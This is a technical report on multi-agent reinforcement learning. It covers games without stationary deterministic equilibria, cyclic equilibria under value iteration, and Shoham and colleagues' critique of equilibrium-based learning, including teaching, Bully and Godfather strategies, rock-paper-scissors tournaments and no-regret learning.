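| State 2, keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, send | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because player 1 then receives a reward of 3 every round in state 2. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too. Player 2 gives up the reward of 1 for keeping but receives 3 one move later, and repeating this is worth about 5.1 in total, compared with 4 for keeping. If player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 also prefers to keep, which is the first case again.

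Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". The need to randomise is surprising because the players move in turn and see everything. In a zero-sum game with alternating moves, neither player would need to randomise.

The game has a unique stationary equilibrium, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. In equilibrium, a player mixes only if both actions have equal Q-values. Here, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1 and to player 2 in state 2.

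The Q-values therefore don't determine how often player 1 should send, yet the exact probability matters. If player 1 sent only half the time, player 2 would do best to keep forever, and player 1 would then do best to send every time.

One can construct a second game with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. Keep the equilibrium Q-values of the first game fixed, and suppose that both players send with probability 1/2 instead. Player 1's move in state 1 is worth 4 to player 2 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends, so state 1 is now worth 5 to player 2. A move by player 2 into state 1 must still have a Q-value of 4. Its immediate reward must therefore be 4 − 3/4 × 5 = 0.25, where it used to be 0. Doing the same for the other moves gives the rewards in the third column (player 1's numbers come first):

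| Move | Rewards in the first game | Rewards in the second game | Equilibrium Q-values in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| State 1, send | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, keep | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| State 2, send | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

The second game also has no equilibrium in fixed choices, and its only stationary equilibrium is for both players to send half the time. Even a learner that has found the last column exactly can't distinguish the two games from those values alone. Any rule for turning Q-values into a policy therefore gives the same policy for both games, and that policy is wrong for at least one of them. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values.

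The problem is in the second row of the table, where player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending in state 1, but player 2 gets 4 from one and 6 from the other. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs add up to zero, or in a common-payoff game, where they are identical. In both cases, if one player is indifferent between two actions, the other is too, so a learner can safely break ties either way when the players take turns.

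Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned a possible solution but didn't pursue it. A learner could store the value of each state as well as the Q-values and derive its policy from both. They knew of no existing algorithm that did this. It would be enough in this example. In the first game, state 1 is worth 16/3 to player 2, and the only mixture of 4 and 6 that averages 16/3 puts probability 2/3 on sending.

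### What value iteration finds instead

Zinkevich and colleagues also examined value iteration on such games, with a Nash or correlated equilibrium selected in each state. When only one player has a choice, every such equilibrium has that player take an action with the highest Q-value for that player, so the selection rules can differ only in how they break ties.

Starting from values of 0 in the first game, value iteration never settles on the stationary equilibrium. Its choices repeat every five rounds. Each round of computation looks one step further into the future, so reversing the order of the choices gives a plan that the players can follow:

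| Time step | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

The plan repeats every five steps. Once play settles into the cycle, player 1 sends at step 4, and player 2 keeps at steps 5, 1 and 2 and sends at step 3. In every five steps, player 1 receives a reward of 3 three times, while player 2 receives a reward of 3 once and a reward of 1 three times.

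Neither player can gain by departing from this plan. At step 1, for example, player 1 in state 1 expects about 5.19 from keeping and 5.13 from sending. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a plan a cyclic equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a fixed sequence of stationary policies. Unlike tit-for-tat, the sequence does not depend on what either player has done before. Both players do better with this cycle than with the stationary equilibrium. Over the long run, player 1 averages 1.8 points a step instead of about 1.21, and player 2 averages 1.2 instead of about 1.13.

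Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds a cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game after finitely many rounds, whatever values it starts from. Friend and Foe updates instead converge in these games to fixed choices that are neither a stationary nor a cyclic equilibrium.

For other games, the theory guarantees only approximate cycles. The values are bounded, so the computation must eventually produce values close to earlier ones, and the policies in between form a nearly exact cyclic equilibrium. It remained an open question how long this takes and how long the cycle will be.

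Zinkevich and colleagues tested value iteration on randomly generated games, with whole-number rewards from 0 to 99 and a discount factor of 0.75. They first generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration usually reached a stationary equilibrium. Of the games in which it failed, 48 per cent had no equilibrium in fixed choices, and the rest had one that it did not find. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of the games.

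Stationary equilibria were much harder to find when both players moved at once. In the largest of these games, where each player had three actions, there were 26 per cent of cases in which none of eight update rules, including Friend, Foe and five correlated-equilibrium rules, reached a stationary equilibrium. Failures became more common as the number of states grew, because the computation could fall into a cycle in more places. The utilitarian rule converged to a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99 per cent of the time.

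In these planning experiments, the program knew every reward and transition. Players would also need more coordination to follow a cyclic correlated equilibrium than an ordinary correlated one, because they need a common clock as well as a common signal. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a referee who tracks the current stage and advises each player on it. They saw some evidence in Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart's 1999 simulations, where sellers set prices by Q-learning, that cycles arise without such an arrangement.

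## The first version of the critique, 2002 to 2004

While others were still adding variants of Nash-Q, Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager at Stanford University asked why a learner should look for an equilibrium at all. They presented a first version of their argument in 2002 at a workshop of NIPS, a large machine learning conference. They were going against the trend. The University of Pennsylvania (2002) called game theory the emerging "dominant formalism" for multi-agent systems in AI in its description of a tutorial at the same conference.

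A draft followed in May 2003, and in 2004 the three took a revised paper, *On the Agenda(s) of Research on Multi-Agent Learning*, to a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2007) traces this history in a footnote. The 2003 draft is the bluntest of the three texts. Its abstract calls the recent work "flawed" because researchers had not made clear what problem they were solving. The draft ends by jokingly asking colleagues who one day stand on the critics' shoulders not to wear spiked heels.

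### The "Bellman heritage"

Shoham and colleagues used the name "Bellman heritage" for algorithms that descend from Q-learning, which is itself based on Bellman's equations for MDPs. Their examples include minimax-Q, Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, Nash-Q, Friend-or-Foe-Q and Correlated-Q. Most of the cooperative work that Panait and Luke surveyed falls outside this group, so the critique covers only one branch of multi-agent learning.

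They judged the results unproblematic for zero-sum and common-payoff games and awkward beyond them. That is fair for zero-sum games but generous for common-payoff games, where Claus and Boutilier had only conjectured convergence and their learners often settled on a poor equilibrium. The judgment is more accurate about the goal of learning than about the methods. Players with a common payoff all want the highest one, so everyone can agree on whether a learner has succeeded, whereas in a general-sum game one player's success can be another's failure.

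Nash-Q was meant for general-sum games, but its convergence proof requires certain conditions to hold throughout learning. Shoham and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a general-sum game would meet these conditions, and hard to check in advance whether it would. However, Nash-Q had converged in one of Hu and Wellman's grid games even though the conditions were not met.

### Nash equilibrium inside the algorithm

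The critics traced these difficulties to the use of Nash equilibrium, first as an ingredient of the algorithm. Their objections are easiest to see in the game of chicken, which they used for a different purpose later in the draft. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can yield or dare:

| Chicken (general-sum) | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Dare** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

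Yielding guarantees a player at least 1, and no other strategy guarantees as much, so under the minimax criterion a player should yield, whoever the opponent is. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player dares and the other yields, and in the third each player does either with probability one half and averages 1.5. If only one player follows the third equilibrium, that player is not guaranteed even 1, and averages 0.5 against an opponent who always dares, while yielding would earn 1. This is what Shoham and colleagues meant when they wrote that an equilibrium strategy has "no prescriptive force". They thought that, at best, an equilibrium identifies when learning can stop.

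The best defence of equilibria is that advice given to all players at once must be an equilibrium, because otherwise somebody would do better by ignoring it. This works for an adviser whom everyone hears and believes, but the designer of a single agent isn't in that position. Kamar and Hendrix (2006), whose course slides summarise the 2004 paper, add the practical argument that playing an equilibrium is easier than computing forever. They also list two more arguments against equilibria, that the opponent may not wish to play one and that finding one in a large game can be intractable.

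The second objection was that a game may have several equilibria. Restricting attention to games with only one, or assuming that something outside the game picks one, "merely sweeps the problem under the rug". A designer who supplies the software for every player can answer this by building in a selection rule. In chicken, the rule could be that the driver with the lower number plate yields. But the designer could just as well tell both drivers to yield, which gives a higher total payoff than the equilibrium in which each driver mixes evenly, and the same total as the other two equilibria. A designer who controls every player therefore has much less reason to want an equilibrium.

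Shoham and colleagues then asked why an equilibrium of each stage game should matter when the players are in a longer game. As worded, this objection is unfair to Nash-Q, because the payoffs in its stage games are Q-values, which already include future rewards. If the Q-values are correct for the policies in use, and those policies form an equilibrium of the stage game in every state, then no player can gain by changing its policy anywhere, so the policies are also an equilibrium of the whole Markov game.

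The rest of the objection is still serious because, unless the state records earlier moves, Nash-Q's policies exclude the promises and threats that can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Threats also work in repeated chicken. If each driver yields until the other dares, and then dares forever, yielding every round is an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9, even though both drivers yielding is not an equilibrium of the single game.

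The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any attainable average payoffs that give each player more than their minimax value. Crandall and Goodrich (2005) blamed the neglect of this result for the low payoffs of learning algorithms in many repeated general-sum games. The theorem supports the third objection, but it worsens the problem raised by the second, because a repeated game usually has far more equilibria than its stage game.

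### Nash equilibrium as a yardstick

Researchers also used equilibrium to judge algorithms, usually by testing whether copies of the same learner converged to a Nash equilibrium when they played each other. Bowling and Veloso had stated the standard most clearly in 2001, asking that a learner settle on a stationary policy that is a best response to the other players. Shoham and colleagues called this useful but weak, since it again ignores the longer game. They thought game theorists, whose work on learning also focused on convergence to equilibrium, were no clearer about why they wanted it.

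Two learners that settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma pass the test, although each earns 1 a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Learners can also do well while failing the test. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) paired two Q-learners in a version of chicken. Each player gets 3 if both yield and 1 if both dare. If only one dares, it gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. The learners, which each remembered their own previous move, averaged 2.87, while the two players average at most 2.5 in any equilibrium of the single game.

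These learners went through a cycle that took a few dozen rounds. They yielded for a while, then one tried daring and profited until the other adapted, and then both yielded again. Littman and Stone found the result surprising because neither learner could represent a threat.

In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) defended convergence to equilibrium in self-play as one of two minimal requirements, along with optimal play against stationary opponents. There is a good argument for linking the two. If two copies of a learner settle on fixed strategies that do not form an equilibrium, at least one is not playing a best response to a now stationary opponent, and a competent learner should correct that. So a learner that settles ought to settle on an equilibrium. The argument doesn't show that it ought to settle, and it doesn't distinguish a good equilibrium from a bad one.

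### The four problems of 2003

Shoham and colleagues argued in the draft that the field's deeper trouble was its lack of a clear problem statement. They offered four, which they called agendas. Each agenda is a research goal with its own motive and test of success.

One agenda is to describe how people learn when others are learning too. Researchers propose a formal model and compare it with people's behaviour, typically in laboratory experiments. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict human learning in some settings. The critics did not object to this work, but they were less satisfied with game theorists who propose a learning process that seems plausible and then study whether it reaches equilibrium, because there was no agreed test of plausibility.

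The other three agendas concern how agents should learn. In distributed control, one designer is responsible for several agents but can't or won't work out an optimal policy for them, so the designer gives each an adaptive procedure. The test is whether the procedures converge to an optimal joint policy. Crites and Barto's elevator controllers are an example. The critics argued that equilibrium has no role here because an elevator cannot abandon its program for a better one.

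Researchers following the "equilibrium agenda" treat learning rules themselves as strategies. They study when a set of rules, one per player, is in equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by switching to a different rule. Tit-for-tat, if one counts it as a simple learning rule, meets this condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, because two tit-for-tat players cooperate steadily and no other reply to tit-for-tat earns more. Whether a set of rules is in equilibrium depends on how players add up rewards and what each can observe, so researchers must specify both. Shoham and colleagues had seen only one recent attempt, by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2002, and noted that the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps had explicitly rejected the approach in 1993.

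Finally, the "AI agenda" is to find the best learning strategy for one agent, given a fixed class of other agents that it may meet. Shoham and colleagues favoured this agenda, though they admitted that its name was ironic, since most AI researchers weren't pursuing it. If the designer knows how likely each type of opponent is, the designer can aim for the highest expected payoff. Otherwise, the aim can be the highest payoff guaranteed against any member of the class.

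The hard part is describing the class of opponents. A designer might assume that the opponent belongs to a particular family, such as joint-action learners, or that it has a limited number of internal states, or might restrict what it believes. Chang and Kaelbling, in *Playing is believing*, classified learners by their possible strategies and beliefs, and the critics called this work a "striking exception" to the field's neglect of the problem. But an opponent's beliefs may include beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and so on without end. Even when the opponent is well defined, finding the best response can be very hard, and for some opponents no computer program can do it.

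### Where the algorithms fit

Minimax-Q falls under the AI agenda in zero-sum games. Its class of opponents contains every possible opponent, and its goal is the highest guaranteed payoff. It technically meets the same description in general-sum games, but there the class includes opponents who would hurt themselves to hurt the agent, and few designers need to plan for those. The AI agenda therefore depends heavily on which class of opponents is chosen, and the draft offers guidance but no rule for choosing it.

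Shoham and colleagues assigned the work on common-payoff games to distributed control, one of their four research agendas, with the shared payoff representing what the designer wants. "Near as we can tell", they wrote, Nash-Q and its descendants fit none of the four.

Hu and Wellman did not offer Nash-Q as a model of human learning. A designer who controls all the agents would have little use for Nash-Q in the prisoner's dilemma, where it leads both agents to defect. As for the equilibrium agenda, Hu and Wellman proved that the policies converge to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but they did not prove that an agent facing Nash-Q learners would lose by using a different learning rule.

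Nash-Q fits the AI agenda better than the critics concluded. Once it has converged, a Nash-Q policy is a best response to other Nash-Q learners that have selected the same equilibrium. Those learners are a fixed class of opponents, though an extremely narrow one, and Hu and Wellman gave no reason to expect such opponents. Their experiments with single-agent Q-learners as partners also belong to the AI agenda in spirit. The critics acknowledged such comparisons but complained that nobody had connected them to a formal goal or to the convergence proofs.

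The 2004 paper may have included an agenda that fits Nash-Q after all. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) recall that it defined five agendas, and according to Kamar and Hendrix, the added one was learning as an iterative way to compute equilibria and similar solutions. The general complaint about unclear problems persisted. In 2021, *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* listed the lack of a proper problem definition among the field's recurring faults, noting that papers often state only that each agent maximises its own return.

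### Why a learner can lose to a bully

Shoham and colleagues used the game of chicken to show that more sophisticated learning is not always an advantage. A learner can count its opponent's past moves and play the best response to their frequencies. If it expects the opponent to yield with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from yielding and 3q from daring, so it dares when q is above one half and yields when q is below.

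If the learner starts as though it had seen the opponent yield four times and dare once, and the opponent then dares in every round, the learner's estimate of q falls from 4/5 to 4/6, 4/7 and 4/8. The learner dares in the first three rounds, so both players get 0. In the fourth round the two actions look equally good to it. If it breaks the tie by yielding, it yields from then on, earning 1 a round while the opponent earns 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner's total is about 7.3 and the opponent's is about 21.9, slightly more than the 20 that each would earn if both always yielded.

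The learner is right about the opponent's behaviour and makes the best available reply. It loses because it treats that behaviour as fixed, when the opponent chose it to influence the learner. The critics concluded that learning and teaching are inseparable when several agents adapt, because each move responds to the others' past behaviour and influences what they do next.

Littman and Stone had turned the idea into a general strategy called Bully. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each of its actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff given that reply. In the critics' version of chicken, Bully dares, because the opponent's best reply is to yield, which gives Bully 3. If Bully yielded, the opponent would dare and Bully would get 1. Economists call a player who commits first in this way a Stackelberg leader.

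Littman and Stone also designed Godfather, a strategy that works by threats. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, and plays its action from that pair. If the opponent doesn't play the other action, Godfather holds it to its security level in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is tit-for-tat.

They tested both strategies against Q-learners over 30,000 rounds and repeated each match 100 times. The table gives average payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds against a Q-learner that remembers its own previous move. In the assurance game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 2.

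| Game | Another Q-learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken (Littman and Stone's payoffs) | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Bully could hardly have done better in chicken. The Q-learner chose at random in a tenth of the rounds, so even a learner that had fully given in would dare 5 per cent of the time, giving Bully an average of 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. In the prisoner's dilemma, bullying achieves nothing, because defecting is the learner's best reply to whatever Bully commits to. Godfather succeeds there only if the learner has some memory. It averaged 1.38 against a Q-learner without memory, which can't connect the punishment with its own earlier defection.

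The best strategy thus depends on the game and on how the opponent learns, which supports the AI agenda. But Stone and Littman point out in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* that Bully beats the other strategies in chicken but does badly against itself. With the critics' payoffs, two bullies would get 0 in every round. The bullies' designers would then have a reason to change their programs, and which programs they would end up with is a question for the equilibrium agenda.

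Shoham and colleagues accepted that repeated redesign might eventually lead to an equilibrium among learning strategies, but doubted that this would help anyone build an agent. They pointed to the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs trade in several interacting markets. The teams considered how their rivals might behave, but their programs computed no Nash equilibria and mostly predicted prices as if their own trades had no effect on them. The competition shows that teams could build working traders without equilibrium analysis, not that such analysis would have been useless. The critics thought the programs were unlikely to reach an equilibrium "in our lifetime" because there were so many possible strategies, and a team would still have to decide what to enter in the next competition.

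## The 2007 article and its five agendas

In the 2003 draft, Shoham and colleagues asked what the question was if Nash-Q was the answer. They asked the same about multi-agent learning in the title of their 2007 article, *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* The journal *Artificial Intelligence* accepted the article in February 2006 and published it in March 2007 with a set of replies, including Stone (2007), *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*.

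In the 2007 article, the trouble with general-sum games is only the first sign of a wider problem. Shoham and colleagues give it as an example of the field's "frustrating dead ends" because Q-learning had extended well to zero-sum and common-payoff games but less well to others. They complain that researchers in both AI and game theory rarely said which problem a learning rule was meant to solve, or how anyone could tell that it had solved it. A proof that Nash-Q converges in every game would not have answered this complaint, because someone would still have to explain why convergence to an equilibrium is worth having.

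The article deals mostly with repeated games in which every player knows the payoffs and sees everyone's moves, so the players only have to learn how the others play. Littman's soccer players also had to learn the rewards and transitions. Shoham and colleagues meant their remarks to cover such cases too, but they thought the simpler setting was enough to show the difficulties.

### Teaching with a dominated action

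The article's first example is a game with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up in either column, so Up is a dominated action. If the row player always plays Down, a column player who pays attention will settle on Left, and each round the row player earns 2 and the column player earns 1. If the row player always plays Up, the column player's best reply is Right, and they earn 3 and 2. The row player therefore earns more over time by repeating Up, even though Up is never the best choice in a single round.

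The row player earns less at first by doing this. Suppose the column player plays the best response to the frequencies of past moves, has already seen Down ten times, and plays Left when the two actions look equally good. The column player switches to Right once Up makes up more than a third of the moves seen, which takes six rounds of Up. The row player earns 1 instead of 2 in those rounds and 3 instead of 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is about 20.6, compared with 20 for always playing Down. If the column player had seen Down twelve times, the switch would take seven rounds and the total would be 19.6, so the row player would earn more by always playing Down.

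Shoham and colleagues concluded that when several agents adapt, learning can't be separated from teaching, and methods that work well for a single learner aren't necessarily relevant. They had made the first point in 2003 with the game of chicken, where the teacher gains at the learner's expense. In the 2007 game, both players can gain, but only if the row player, who is the teacher, plays Up often enough. If the row player plays Up in 40 per cent of rounds, a frequency-counting column player still plays Right. The row player then averages 3.6 a round and the column player 0.8, less than the 1 the column player would have earned without teaching.

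The example shows that the right action for a single round can be the wrong one to repeat, and that the value of a learning rule depends on how the other player learns. It doesn't show that teaching usually raises the teacher's payoff. A column player who follows the minimax criterion plays Left two thirds of the time whatever the row player does, and against such a player Up averages 1.67 and Down 2.67. The example counts against playing the stage game's equilibrium in every round, but not against equilibrium in general. If the column player would answer a single Down by playing Left forever, then Up and Right in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game at a discount factor of 0.9, because the row player gets 30 by keeping to it and at most 22 by deviating.

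Shoham and Powers later included this interaction in their definition of the field. In their encyclopedia entry *Multi-agent Learning* (2017), they say the field's key feature is that one agent's learning affects the learning of others. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2012) titled their textbook's chapter on the subject *Learning and Teaching*.

### Rock-paper-scissors tournaments

The second example is rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game. In 2003 the critics had called the results for such games unproblematic. The only equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third. Shoham and colleagues asked whether a reader who entered a rock-paper-scissors tournament would simply do that, and answered that anyone who did would not win.

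Their evidence, which they admitted choosing partly for humour, was the world championship held in Toronto in October 2005, with 495 entrants. The winner, a local lawyer named Andrew Bergel, told a newspaper that he had "read the minds of my competitors". An equilibrium player wins against any opponent with probability one half. If the event was a plain knockout, a field of 495 needs nine rounds, so an equilibrium player had about 1 chance in 500 of winning it, the same as the average entrant. Someone who could read opponents well enough to win 60 per cent of matches would have had about 1 chance in 100. One winner's account of his own method is thin evidence of which kind of player he was.

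Programs provide a better test because they can play thousands of rounds. Darse Billings, who organised a contest for them, told entrants in 1999 that they could not enter the random player and shouldn't want to. *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) explains that it was bound to finish in the middle because it can't exploit the weaker programs. The scores in a round-robin contest where every point counts add up to zero, so the random player's expected score of zero puts it in the middle. Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which takes a risk to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

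Even that guarantee holds only if nobody can predict the moves. One entrant, Tim Dierks, wrote a program that reconstructed the contest's random number generator and won every round against the random player. Billings congratulated him but kept the program out of the official event.

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues played 43 programs from Billings's two contests against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. Always choosing at random won as many rounds as it lost, on average. The best program, Greenberg, averaged 288 more wins than losses per match, and the runner-up, Iocaine Powder, averaged 255 more.

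Iocaine Powder predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, using overall frequencies and earlier stretches of play that resemble the latest one. For each prediction, it computes the move that beats the predicted move, the move that would beat an opponent who expected that reply, and so on. It then uses the strategy that would have done best so far.

None of the 43 beat Greenberg by more than 4 rounds in 1,000 on average, though one would expect such a program to be vulnerable to a cleverer opponent. Against this field, Greenberg was nearly as safe as random play. An opponent built to exploit it might do better. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each of the 43, they found larger weaknesses on average than the contestants had found in one another.

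The contests confirm that an equilibrium player doesn't finish first in a mixed field. But the organiser had deliberately included weak programs, such as one that always plays rock and another that follows the digits of pi. A program that beats the rock player every time gains 1,000 points from that match, which adds 23 to its average over the field. In a field of equilibrium players, nobody could gain anything by prediction. The example therefore shows that the best strategy depends on who else has entered, but it gives little guidance on preparing for an unknown and possibly expert opponent. Minimax-Q would also finish in the middle, even after learning rock-paper-scissors perfectly.

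Shoham and colleagues concluded that an equilibrium is a poor guide to what players will do or should do in complex games. A strategy for a repeated game specifies a move after every possible history, and ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors already have about 3.5 billion histories. They thought it unreasonable to expect players to survey such a large space. They believed that equilibria become more instructive as the stage game gets simpler and the repetition longer, and that two players who kept playing rock-paper-scissors long enough would tend towards choosing each move with equal probability. They also named cases where approximate equilibria had helped designers, including poker and one program in the Trading Agent Competition.

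### Fictitious play and other learners with a model

Shoham and colleagues then describe three families of learner. Learners in the first family keep a model of the opponent, play the best response to it, and update the model after each round. The oldest of these is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951 and which models the opponent by counting its past moves. Uther and Veloso apply the same idea in their counting learners, as do Claus and Boutilier.

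Suppose an opponent has played rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper. A fictitious player assumes that the opponent's mixed strategy is 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Against that mixture, rock has an average payoff of −0.2, paper 0.2 and scissors 0, so the player chooses paper next. In "smooth" versions, the player usually chooses the best response but sometimes chooses another move.

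Game theorists had proved that when both players in a two-player game use fictitious play, the frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, in almost all games where each player has two actions, and in games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. There is no such guarantee for games in general.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's rational learning (1993) uses a richer model of the opponent. The learner starts with probabilities for whole strategies of the repeated game and updates them by Bayes' rule. In the article's example, the learner gives probability 1/2 to an opponent who mixes evenly in every round and spreads the other half over opponents who play rock k times (k ≥ 2) and then mix evenly. If the opponent opens with rock, the probability of even mixing throughout falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and after a second rock it falls to 1/10. Once the opponent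 plays anything else, the learner is certain that the opponent will mix evenly from then on.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that such learners eventually predict each other correctly and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but they needed a strong assumption, roughly that no learner's starting beliefs rule out what the others will actually do. This assumption can easily fail, as the example shows. If the opponent always plays scissors, the learner becomes certain after the first round that the opponent is mixing evenly, and no number of further scissors will change that belief.

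Learners in the second family do not model the opponent, but learn from experience how well their own actions do. This family includes Q-learning and its descendants, such as minimax-Q. Shoham and colleagues chose not to describe Nash-Q and Correlated-Q, because they are more complicated to describe and their results had been less satisfactory.

### Regret, and why it rules out cooperation

The third family tries to minimise regret, which compares what a player earned with what one fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. If the player chose aₖ and the opponent oₖ in round k, the regret for action a after t rounds is

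r(a) = Σ [R(a, oₖ) − R(aₖ, oₖ)], summed over rounds k = 1 to t

If the learner had answered the same five moves as before (rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper) with rock every time, it would have scored −1. Always playing paper would have scored 1, and always playing scissors 0. The regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. Shoham and colleagues take as their representative a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, in which the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. The learner would next play paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

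A learning rule has no regret if the largest regret, divided by the number of rounds, falls to zero or below in the long run whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, some fixed action always earns at least the minimax value against the opponent's observed frequencies, so a no-regret learner's long-run average is at least that value. It can earn more against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, its average payoff against someone who always plays rock approaches 1, while minimax play averages 0.

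However, the comparison with fixed actions misses simple patterns in an opponent's play. One of the programs in the rock-paper-scissors contests plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation. Every fixed action averages 0 against it, so a learner can have no regret and win nothing. Anyone who noticed the pattern would win every round. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed in 1998 that a learner should also adapt to such patterns.

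Shoham and colleagues credited this family with starting from a criterion of success instead of a procedure. They objected to the criterion itself, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. With the payoffs given earlier in this report, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 100 rounds earn 300 points each. Defecting against the same 100 moves would have earned 500, so each player has a regret of 200, or 2 a round, and this per-round regret never shrinks. Since defection earns more against either move, a learner can have no regret only if it almost always defects, and two such learners earn about 1 point a round each.

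A player who had always defected against tit-for-tat would have earned 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, for a total of 104 rather than 500. Regret calculations assume that the opponent would have made the same moves regardless, so they leave out any influence of one player on the other. The same assumption makes teaching fail in the Up and Down game. While the other player chooses Right, the row player, who is the teacher, accumulates a regret of 1 for every round of Up, and a no-regret rule would eventually force a return to Down.

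This objection doesn't apply to rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who ignores the learner, because there the imagined total is also the true one. How serious it is depends on how much the opponent responds to the learner. The theory also covered only repeated games, since researchers had difficulty extending regret to Markov games with several states.

### What should a result about learning show?

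Shoham and colleagues sorted the existing theorems by what they establish: that play converges to an equilibrium of the stage game when all players use the same rule (self-play), that a learner comes to predict its opponent, or that its payoff exceeds some threshold. Most were about convergence, which raised the questions of why research should focus on self-play and on only two players, why it should examine the strategies players settle on rather than their payoffs, and whether it matters if learners never settle.

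The last two questions have a good answer for zero-sum games. A player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, so a proof that an algorithm converges to equilibrium also establishes the payoff it will reach. Researchers could keep convergence as their criterion when they moved from minimax-Q to general-sum games without noticing that it no longer determined the payoff.

Self-play is harder to defend. It makes sense if a single designer supplies all the players, or if a rule is so successful that everyone adopts it, but otherwise it may be a poor guide. Lanctot and colleagues trained standard learning agents against separate copies of the same algorithm, then tested them against the 43 contest programs. These agents won at most 18 more rounds per 1,000 than they lost, and many lost heavily. The best agent trained against the contest programs themselves won an average of 258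 more per 1,000 than it lost. It had the advantage of practising on the opponents it would meet, but the size of the gap suggests that a learner finds out little about other kinds of opponent by playing its own kind.

The minimax theorem is about two-player games. Shoham and colleagues left open whether researchers kept to two players for convenience or because larger groups mattered less.

### The five agendas

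Shoham and colleagues attributed the confusion to researchers mixing several goals without stating them. They identified five that they considered coherent, each with its own motive and test.

Under the *computational* agenda, a learning rule is a method of calculating some property of a game, usually an equilibrium, and the players are imaginary. The test is whether the rule finds that property, and how efficiently. Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to solve zero-sum games. Linear programming solves the same problem exactly, but fictitious play needs only counting and comparing. Shoham and colleagues thought such methods were rarely the most efficient, though sometimes useful as "quick-and-dirty" ones.

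Under the *descriptive* agenda, researchers still look for models that match how people learn, like those Erev and Roth review, but the learners may now also be animals or organisations. Shoham and colleagues again complained that game theorists sometimes rush to prove that a learning rule converges without showing that anyone learns that way. They suspected that the motive was to find a process that would support the notion of equilibrium.

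Researchers pursuing the *normative* agenda, a name chosen "for lack of a better term", ask, as in 2003, which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. Shoham and colleagues still knew of only one real example of such research. The article asks, as an example, whether fictitious play and Q-learning, with suitable starting values, are in equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't give an answer, but Littman and Stone's results suggest that the answer depends on the starting values and the Q-learner's memory. A fictitious player always defects, because defection is the best response to any frequencies of the opponent's moves. If the Q-learner starts out defecting and never explores, neither player can gain by switching to another rule. But against a Q-learner that explores and remembers its own last move, Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy earned more than twice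 as much as constant defection. A fictitious player facing that Q-learner would therefore gain by switching, so the pair is not in equilibrium.

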